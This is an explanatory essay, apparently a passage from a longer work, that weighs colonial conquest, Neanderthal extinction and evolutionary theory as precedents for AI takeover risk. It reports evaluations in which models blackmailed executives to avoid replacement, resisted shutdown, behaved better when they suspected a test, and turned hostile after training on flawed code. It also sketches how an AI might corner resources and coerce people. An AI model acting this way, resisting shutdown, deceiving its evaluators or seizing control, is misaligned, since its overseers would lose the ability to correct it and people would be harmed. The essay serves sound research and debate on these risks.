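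Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating raid and trade as alternatives. In their model, the settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Indigenous people choose how hard to resist, and the settlers then make an offer for the land. Violence includes driving away game and disrupting food supplies as well as attacking people. Using it early helps the settlers because it makes refusing the offer worse for the Indigenous people. They also find that outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price of the land.

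A powerful AI system could follow the same sequence. It might buy up energy and farmland until people had few alternatives, then offer them terms they would be foolish to refuse. If it could build soldiers, they would be cheap and have no families at home to object to the war.

### Where settlers died

Another explanation is how likely the colonizers were to survive. In 2001 Acemoglu, Robinson and the economist Simon Johnson argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could stay healthy, and set up courts and legislatures there to protect property. Where settlers died of malaria and yellow fever, the colonizers sent a few officials to extract what they could. Both sets of institutions, they argued, remained after colonial rule ended.

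To test this, they collected death rates among European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies. The rates ran from about 9 deaths a year per 1,000 in New Zealand to 2,940 in Mali. (A rate can exceed 1,000 if replacements keep arriving and dying within the year.) In the late twentieth century, countries where Europeans had died faster were poorer and protected property less well against seizure. The researchers reasoned that settler deaths two centuries ago were unlikely to affect incomes today except through institutions, so the comparison could show that institutions cause prosperity.

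David Albouy challenged the data in 2012. He found that "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" had no local death rate for 36 of its 64 countries and used rates from places judged similar. The paper also mixed rates for soldiers on campaign, who die faster, with rates for soldiers in barracks. When he corrected these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions became too weak to support the paper's conclusion. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that their result survives if one limits the influence of the most extreme rates, and the question is still open.

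They may be right, but they measure success by the income of a country's current residents. By that measure, the United States, Australia and New Zealand are the best outcomes of colonization. But the climate that kept British settlers healthy was a disaster for the Aboriginal Tasmanians, because it brought more settlers. An AI system that could run its machines anywhere on earth would be more like those settlers than like a few feverish officials on the coast, who had to leave most of the country to its inhabitants.

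### Bargaining with AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has used theories of war to ask whether AI and humanity would fight. Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Goldstein thinks two common causes of war are unusually likely in this case. One is that each side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. The other is that a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

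The Lakota received such a promise in 1868, when the United States guaranteed them the Black Hills by treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. A declining party that expects such a promise to be broken has a reason to fight early, while it still can.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026), argues that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. The paper suggests giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future profits if it attacked.

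Suppose trade with people is worth $10 billion a year to an AI system, and attacking them would gain it $60 billion once but end the trade. If it expects to need people for ten more years, peace is worth $100 billion, so it does better to keep trading. But if it expects to need them for only three, peace is worth $30 billion and it does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are not a complete solution, and they leave out the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans.

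Mohseni focuses on those systems and on what people would get from a peaceful bargain. In bargaining theory, a side's disagreement point is what it would have if the talks failed, and it can count on getting only that much. A stronger party can push the weaker party's disagreement point below what the weaker party had before they met. The weaker party then signs willingly but is still worse off than if the stronger one had never come, as many Indian nations were after signing treaties.

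Mohseni's model gives a condition for avoiding this when the AI doesn't care about people at all. The share of its output that the AI would lose without human help, plus the share that people could destroy in a conflict, must exceed the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If people need 20 per cent, the AI would lose 15 per cent without them, and they could destroy 10 per cent, the total is 25 per cent and a good enough bargain may be possible. If the AI's loss falls to 5 per cent, the total is 15 per cent and no such bargain exists, however well people negotiate.

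In the model, the weaker side also does worse when it fails to act together. If several groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. Cortés benefited from a similar division when he found cities willing to join him against the Aztecs. Competition among AI systems would help people, as competition between Britain and France helped Siam. But people could get no more than the value of what they contribute.

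Agreements between unequal parties seem to hold while both sides keep gaining from them, or while the weaker side can harm the stronger side for breaking them. A court could also enforce them if it had power over the stronger side. Against a superintelligent system, the enforcer would probably have to be another AI, which would need a reason to care about people. Mohseni recommends working out now how to bind AI systems to future terms, while people can still stop the development of systems that don't need humans.

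Mohseni discusses Matthew Barnett's objection that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees as long as the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. Some colonized peoples did survive this way. In 1838 officials pressed Native communities in Michigan to move west, and most managed to stay, probably because settlers wanted their land less than they wanted land in Georgia. This protection is fragile, and the Lakota lost it when someone found gold on their land.

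### Who regained independence

People who doubt that control leads to ruin often point out that most colonized countries eventually became independent. More than eighty colonies have done so since 1945, including India and nearly all of Africa. This is good evidence against the claim that stronger parties never lose their power.

But the count includes countries where the original inhabitants never got their independence. When the United States broke away from Britain in 1776, the settlers became independent but the Cherokee did not. Candela and Geloso note that relations between settlers and Native Americans grew more violent after American independence, and that the same happened in Canada after 1867. Britain had paid for frontier wars, so it had some reason to avoid them. If we count peoples instead of countries, the record also includes those who could not form a government when the empires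 withdrew, such as the Taíno of Hispaniola, who lost their society within two generations, and the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829.

The peoples who did regain independence had usually remained a large majority in their own countries, and their rulers still relied on them. In February 1946 thousands of Indian sailors mutinied against the British, who could no longer be sure of the forces that kept them in power. The colonizers had also exhausted themselves fighting one another in two world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the old empires for their own reasons.

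Independence also came late. India gained it 190 years after the East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757. Even if a forecaster counts this as recovery, several generations had lived and died under British rule by then.

### Human on both sides

Colonizers and colonized had the same kind of brain, so the capability gap between them was in technology and organization, and the weaker side could close much of it by learning. Plains peoples became expert riders within a few generations of getting horses, Ethiopians learned to use European rifles, and Indian lawyers trained in London argued for independence in English. People could probably learn some things from a superintelligent system too, but they could not learn to think as well as it does. If most empires ended because the colonized caught up, the history of decolonization offers little hope of ending an AI's rule.

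The colonized could also make moral appeals that their rulers understood. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar, spent decades describing the cruelty he had seen in the Americas, and in 1542 the Spanish crown passed laws to phase out the grants of Indian labour on which many colonists lived. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and the crown repealed part of them. Appeals like his worked best on people far away who had less to lose. Mohandas Gandhi had more success four centuries later, when British voters could read in their newspapers about the beating of unarmed protesters.

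An AI system trained on human writing would understand such an appeal, but whether the appeal would move it depends on its motives. Colonial history is little help in predicting those motives, because the Spaniards who read Las Casas already shared his religion and knew what hunger and grief were like.

Colonizers also needed the same physical things as the people they ruled. This made them fiercer competitors for good farmland than an AI system might be, since AI doesn't need food. But because they wanted to live on the land they seized or sell its crops, they had to keep its air breathable and its water fit to drink, so the conquered country remained habitable for humans.

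## Humans and their ancestral and sister species

Humans once shared the earth with other kinds of human, all of which have disappeared. "Our evolutionary relatives" covers three relationships that have little in common, though people sometimes treat these disappearances as a precedent for what happens when a more capable species arrives.

The direct ancestors of modern humans changed over many generations into populations that biologists call by a different name. Modern humans never met these ancestors, so they never treated them well or badly. Sister species branched off from the human line and lived at the same time as modern humans. The best known are the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia and the Denisovans of Asia. Scientists know the Denisovans from a few fossils and a good deal of DNA. Living apes are more distant relatives, and their treatment by humans belongs with the record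 of how humans treat other animals.

A species can be both an ancestor and a contemporary of *Homo sapiens*. Some populations of *Homo erectus* were probably human ancestors, while others survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa.

### Which species produced its own superior

Edoardo Campanella, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, mixes ancestors with cousins when he retells Russell's gorilla problem in Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?*. He writes that about ten million years ago, the gorillas' ancestors happened to produce the line that led to humans. In the full article, reprinted in the Taipei Times, he says they “inadvertently spawned” a cleverer species whose evolution implied their own marginalization. He warns that people now risk creating something that outsmarts them by design.

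Nobody marginalized the common ancestors of humans and gorillas, which had been gone for millions of years before any human lived. Humans did marginalize gorillas but did not descend from them. So no species in this history created a superior one and then had to live under it, which is what Campanella fears will happen to humanity. The story works as a comparison between gorillas and people, but their shared ancestry does not strengthen it.

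The same confusion can distort a count of extinctions. A list of vanished human species includes both ancestors with eight billion living descendants and species that modern humans may have driven out. Only the sister species are evidence of how a newcomer affects those already there, and of these, scientists know most about the Neanderthals.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for several hundred thousand years when modern humans arrived from Africa. A tooth from a French cave suggests that some modern humans got there about 54,000 years ago, and others had reached Germany by about 47,000 years ago. Most archaeologists think the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) puts the overlap at 10,000 to 15,000 years across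 Europe and the Levant, but only a few thousand years in western Europe.

Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. People with ancestry from outside Africa get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and most Africans have less. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues used more than 300 ancient and modern genomes to work out when this DNA arrived. Inherited stretches of DNA break into shorter pieces over the generations, so long Neanderthal stretches indicate a recent Neanderthal ancestor. The researchers concluded that most of the mixing happened in a single period that began about 50,500 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years.

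In the same year, Arev Sümer and colleagues reached a similar date of 45,000 to 49,000 years ago from the remains of people who lived in Germany and the Czech Republic. These early Europeans were modern humans, but they too belonged to a small population that has no living descendants.

Also in 2024, Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues found that Neanderthals carried 2.5 to 3.7 per cent modern human DNA from at least two earlier periods of contact, around 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Earlier researchers had counted this DNA as part of the Neanderthals' own genetic diversity, which made the population look larger than it was. Li and colleagues lowered the estimate of its effective size from about 3,400 to 2,400. Effective size is the size of an idealized population that would undergo the same amount of random genetic change. The actual number of Neanderthals was higher, perhaps between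 5,000 and 70,000.

Neanderthals were also scattered. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues reported in 2024 that one of the last Neanderthals in France came from a lineage that had not mixed with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years.

### Why they disappeared

Many researchers think modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals, perhaps because they ate a wider range of foods or had better tools, language or social networks. But *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* lists findings that complicate this account, including flexible diets, complex technology and signs of symbolic behaviour among Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman write that archaeologists cannot distinguish between the two groups' tools from that period in the Levant.

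There is little direct evidence of violence. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that a thrown spear could have caused, but nobody knows whether one did or who threw it. *Living on the edge* estimates that Neanderthals lived too far apart for fighting or infection to explain more than local losses. It also found that a lasting drop of just under 1.5 per cent in survival among the youngest children would have wiped out the whole population in less than 2,000 years. Modern humans could have caused such a drop without attacking anyone, by taking slightly more than their share of the game.

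The climate also swung sharply in this period, though Neanderthals had lived through earlier cold spells.

Another possibility is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. If each wave of newcomers contributed 10 per cent of a community's genes (an invented figure), the Neanderthal share would fall to 90 per cent after one wave, 81 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after 44. However, Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues sequenced five of the last Neanderthals in 2018 and found no sign of recent modern human ancestors. This is evidence against absorption, though five individuals are too few to rule it out.

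### Two models that need no superiority

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether chance and migration alone could explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals. In their model, modern humans live in bands in Africa and Neanderthals live in bands in Europe and the Levant. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region takes its place. Neither species has an advantage, and they do not interbreed. Occasionally a band from Africa reaches Europe and fills a vacant place.

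Under these rules the Neanderthals always disappear in the end, because more modern humans arrive if those in Europe die out, while the Neanderthals have no reserve population elsewhere. If Europe has room for 100 bands, a newly settled band has the same 1 in 100 chance as any other that its descendants will eventually fill the continent. Most newcomers fail, but after 300 independent attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95 per cent.

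The model also fits the archaeological dates fairly well. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, an overlap of 12,000 years would count against it only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. Kolodny and Feldman then let Neanderthals migrate to Africa too. The species with the larger population still usually won, and its odds of winning were greater than the ratio of the two populations. If Africa had five times as many bands, the odds in favour of modern humans were close to 25 to 1.

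The result is certain only because the model provides an endless supply of newcomers. Someone who believes that modern humans were more capable could reply that their greater capability is why there were so many of them to migrate. Kolodny and Feldman claim that the replacement itself does not prove that modern humans had an advantage, though they do not deny that they may have had one.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left modern humans out altogether. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, started with populations of between 50 and 5,000, and ran each simulation ten times over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. A more serious problem was the Allee effect, in which animals in a sparse population breed less, for example because they have trouble finding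 mates. The model uses the formula

E = p × N / (N + A)

where E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p is what that share would be if numbers were no obstacle, N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. The researchers set p at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, E falls to 0.25, or one birth every four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. With A at 200 the gap was 3.6 years, and at least one of the ten did.

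Average gaps of four years between births are common among living hunter-gatherers, so Neanderthals could have been in danger even if their birth spacing was ordinary. But such hunter-gatherers have survived, presumably because fewer of their children die, so the conclusion depends heavily on the death rates the researchers chose.

The timing is a bigger difficulty, because Neanderthal numbers had been low for several hundred thousand years, yet they vanished soon after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive by luck for a very long time, and that modern humans may have hastened the Neanderthals' extinction just by settling between their groups and isolating them from one another. The second explanation seems more plausible than pure coincidence, and it still requires no hostility or superior intelligence.

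### A perfect record with no agreed cause

At least two other human species, on Flores and in the Philippines, also seem to have vanished in the last 100,000 years. Every sister species is gone, so the base rate of disappearance is 100 per cent.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only a handful of cases, some may share a cause, and it is unclear whether modern humans even met the species on Flores. The count is also biased because only survivors can make it. If chance had left only one human species alive, its members would still find that all the others had gone, and they might well credit their own intelligence.

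The bigger problem for a forecaster is that researchers know the outcome but disagree about the cause, and each explanation would have different implications for AI.

| Main cause | What it would suggest about humans and AI |
|---|---|
| Competition | AI systems that were better at getting land and energy could displace people without attacking them. |
| Violence | The danger would depend on whether AI systems had a reason to attack. |
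| Climate | It would suggest little, unless AI changed the conditions people need to live. |
| Small numbers | More than eight billion people would be much safer than a few thousand Neanderthals. |
| Chance and one-way migration | People could lose ground even to AI systems no better than themselves, if they rarely won any back. |
| Absorption | The outcome would depend on whether people and AI could merge, and on what terms. |

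Several of these causes probably worked together, which makes it even harder to say how much of the 100 per cent applies to AI. The Neanderthal case shows that a human species can disappear after a similar one arrives, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how likely that is when the newcomer is a machine.

### Whether absorption is survival

AI systems have no genes, so they cannot interbreed with people. The closest equivalent to interbreeding today may be training on human writing, which passes on some of a culture. People could also join themselves to machines, for instance through brain implants.

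The biologist Paul Rainey describes a more thorough merger in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). If every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used, person and system would be inherited together, and natural selection could favour some pairs over others. Rainey also considers AI systems that reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as some microbes do with their hosts.

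People might not be in charge of such a partnership. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria that long ago joined with another microbe. They have since lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus largely controls them. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar role, essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

Whether this counts as survival depends on what one wants to survive. If six billion people each carry 1.5 per cent Neanderthal DNA, together they carry as much as 90 million Neanderthals did, far more than ever lived at one time. But no Neanderthals are left, and nobody speaks their languages or knows what they believed. The surviving pieces cover only around 40 per cent of their genome, because many others were lost by chance or harmed the people who inherited them.

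AI systems might similarly keep the parts of human culture that were useful to them and drop the rest. That might satisfy someone who cares about mathematics or music, but it would not satisfy someone who wants there to be people in a thousand years.

We also can't tell much from absorption about how people would fare while it was happening. A Neanderthal who joined a band of modern humans may have been a welcome partner or a captive, and the DNA would look the same. A gradual merger that people chose, and could leave, would be very different from one in which those who refused could no longer earn a living, even if both produced the same descendants.

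### Hendrycks on natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI could replace humans through natural selection. Selection can occur without DNA, he points out, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

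Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. A company whose AI system never breaks the law may lose business to one whose system breaks it when it can avoid getting caught. A system that has become awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to replace. Competition pushes companies and armies to hand over more decisions to such systems, and each handover makes the process harder to reverse.

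Even a small advantage can make a selfish trait common. Suppose one AI system in a hundred has such a trait, and these systems make 10 per cent more copies of themselves in each round than the others do. After about 48 rounds, they would be half the population. Humans take decades to raise a new generation, but Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through many generations very quickly.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet all three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In the example above, if developers also discarded a fifth of the selfish systems in each round, the trait would become less common, since 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.88, which is below 1.

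This objection is strong as long as developers can recognize the trait. Breeders have also selected for traits they did not want, as when their preference for flat-faced pugs produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks notes that a system can spread by only appearing useful, and customers who prefer flattering answers may already be selecting for such systems. A selfish system that understood the selection process could also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the deception does not explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, but the system could still deceive people.

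Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that living things have to keep themselves going, whereas language models produce answers for other people and get their goals from users' prompts. He concludes that the models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This describes a chatbot answering questions better than a system told to run a business for a year and protect it from rivals. That system's goal would still come from a prompt, but the system might pursue it for a long time with nobody watching.

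Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could favour the ones that best resist being switched off. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish systems that people breed from systems that evolve in open environments. They think evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. They want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

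Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this danger is further off than they suggest. He adds that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated, after centuries of effort. If AI systems began to spread and evolve by themselves, they might be just as hard to get rid of.

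## The charge that these comparisons are anthropomorphic

No AI system has had to compete for food or mates. Some critics think this makes human history a useless guide to how AI would behave. They accuse people who rely on it of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives or traits to something without evidence that it has them.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects two of the precedents in an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science printed as *We're told to fear robots*. The argument he opposes is that a super-smart AI would domesticate, enslave or exterminate people, because humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated others. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation, and he compares it to worrying that jet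 planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Intelligence, he argues, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got theirs from natural selection, a competitive process that bundled reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. Engineers could design an equally intelligent system without that desire.

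The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and added evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain why only the males fight, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

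The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But most of what people do to animals doesn't depend on such a wish. Farmers drain marshes for dry land and keep pigs for meat. Even a peaceful female elephant will push over a tree with a nest in it to get at the leaves. The objection works well against someone who expects AI systems to behave like conquistadors who enjoy conquest, but less well against someone who expects them to harm weaker agents while pursuing other goals, as farmers do.

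Pinker could reply that a taste for bacon is evolved too. An AI system won't have that taste, but if it acts on its own, it will be trying to achieve something, and that usually takes energy, materials and space.

### What an agent needs whatever it wants

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), he uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Damage would interrupt its chess, so it has a reason to store copies of its data in several places. Adding checkers to its goals would make it play less chess, so it has a reason to prevent that too.

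Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

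Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism. He agrees with Pinker that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and his examples include an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Pinker concludes from this that AI need not want power, but Bostrom concludes that even such an AI would often find power useful.

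Zador and LeCun's article started an online argument with Stuart Russell, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 per cent chance of intervening. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 to the robot and pressing it is worth 1, so the robot presses it even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

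LeCun replied that only an unbelievably stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. If the designer deducts 0.5 for switching off a human, pressing the button is worth only 0.5, so the robot presses it only if its chance of being switched off exceeds 50 per cent. He added that people could correct the objective when problems appeared, or build a second machine to stop the first. Zador thought that attacking people would rarely be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate.

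During the argument, LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because capable people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, because those people noticed the mistake and changed the objective. But Facebook's software did not try to stop them, and the dispute is about a system that might.

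In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what the argument can establish when we know nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices decision theory would lead us to expect. One of his criticisms is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get many things he wants, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

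Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

His result counts against the claim that nearly every possible mind would seize power. It applies less directly to real systems, because developers don't pick goals at random. They want systems that can run a business or carry out months of research, and money, computing power and staying switched on nearly always help with long, open-ended tasks like these.

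Even if an AI system did seek control, how it treated people afterwards would depend on its final goals. Suppose one system wants to calculate the digits of pi and another wants to cure human diseases. Both could use more power stations and might take over a valley to build them. The second has an obvious reason to find the valley's residents somewhere else to live, and the first has none. Bostrom notes that the first might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, but that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying people. So the prediction of terrible treatment needs a further premise, that the system's final goals leave people out.

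### Kindness is evolved too

Anyone who rejects the animal precedent as anthropomorphic should also reject the parental one, because if human behaviour is no evidence that AI will want to dominate, it is no evidence that AI will be kind either. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their infants, so a mother's devotion has the same kind of origin as a conqueror's ambition. The compassion that Hume relied on to restrain the strong also has this kind of origin.

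In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to annihilate anyone. This is a fair joke about male technologists, but women's motives also evolved, so his alternative is modelled on humans too. His other example is better. The shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. No such animal evolved, but a designed mind might be like that, or it might equally have goals that no conqueror ever had.

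LeCun is more consistent, since he wants developers to build in empathy and subservience instead of expecting them to arise by themselves.

The precedents also share a weakness, because farmers, parents, officials, conquistadors and the people who replaced the Neanderthals all belong to one species, and states and companies are made up of its members. Bostrom asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small cluster. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, had nearly identical brains.

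Statisticians have a formula for how much a sample tells us when its cases resemble one another. If there are n cases and the correlation between any two is ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Nobody knows what ρ is for the ways in which humans treat weaker parties. If it were 0.5, a thousand human cases would tell us about as much about minds in general as two unrelated minds would. If it were 0.1, they would be worth about ten.

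People treat dogs, pigs and infants very differently, so the human record can still show how circumstances change what one kind of mind does. Some of those circumstances might affect other agents in similar ways. Ants that drink the sugary liquid aphids produce will defend the aphids against ladybirds, much as farmers protect cattle from wolves. An ant's mind is very unlike a farmer's, so depending on a weaker creature seems to affect how more than one kind of mind treats it, though ants and people are both products of evolution.

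### Alien drives or human ones

Bostrom thought that one way to predict a superintelligence's motives might be through inheritance, since a digital copy of a human brain might keep the motives of the original. Developers train today's language models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust them using ratings and tests. Although these models are not copies of anyone's brain, they might have picked up human motives along with human language.

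In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect training to leave an AI with preferences that are almost impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but also left them with a taste for ice cream. An online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour that they think fit this theory of "alien drives". Models blackmailed people or schemed against them, chose to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario, and cheated on coding tasks. Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusion or suicide.

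Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. They think a "human drives" theory fits the cases better, and add that such behaviour is rare. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer. But Collier, who does worry about superintelligence, makes a similar point in *More Was Possible*. She says that when models trained on human writing have acted against people's interests, the motives have not been very alien. Flattery, for instance, makes money for the company by keeping users coming back.

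The view that AI systems resemble humans is less comforting than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans should be too. But if AI systems do have human drives, the charge of anthropomorphism is much weaker, and the precedents become better evidence. Ordinary people, most of them kind to their neighbours, built the sheds in which chickens live and took the Cherokee's land.

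The two sides also disagree about whether good behaviour shows good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could just as easily suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. That is sensible about coworkers, because we know that hardly any of them are poisoners. But the comparison applies a base rate for humans to AI systems, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems belong in the same class as humans.

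Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a person's upbringing. They say, for example, that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. Medieval Europe was such a culture, but its bankers disguised interest as fees for exchanging currency. Their upbringing taught them to condemn interest but was less effective at controlling what they did when they could make money from it.

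### Evidence from current systems

In 2025 Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies where they could read email and act on their own, VentureBeat reported. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it with another AI system. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 in 80 and DeepSeek R1 in 79, according to iAfrica. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs of an adjusted version. Rules such as not endangering people reduced harmful behaviour but did not end it. The Decoder reported that the models were mostly safe only when nothing threatened them and their goals did not conflict with the company's.

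These scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had left the models few good options. Still, one version of the test helps to separate the possible motives. An agent that only wants its goals achieved has little reason to resist a successor with the same goals, and Bostrom says that a software agent need not care which copy of itself survives. Most people would care. The blackmail scenario first appeared in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. According to that report, the model still resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied different values. That increase fits instrumental convergence. Blackmail against a successor with the same values looks more like a human fear of death, or an imitation of one. Models have been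 trained on many human stories about computers that fight to stay switched on, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model was only playing a part in a story, we might expect it to misbehave more when the situation seemed fictional. However, a model that has learned to behave well when it suspects a test would produce the same pattern whatever its motives.

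Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even when told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. In those runs the models seem to have been trying to finish the job, like Russell's coffee robot, rather than acting on a separate wish to survive. Palisade later reported that some models, including Grok 4, resisted even when the instructions forbade it, so confusion may not explain every case.

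Other experiments looked at where motives come from. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. When tested on a set of unrelated questions, the model gave hostile answers about a fifth of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Researchers at OpenAI later traced this kind of change partly to a pattern inside the network that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The model seems to have learned from the flawed code what sort of character would write it. That is a very human way to generalize. But nobody had trained the model to be hostile, so the result also counts against the idea that developers get what they train for.

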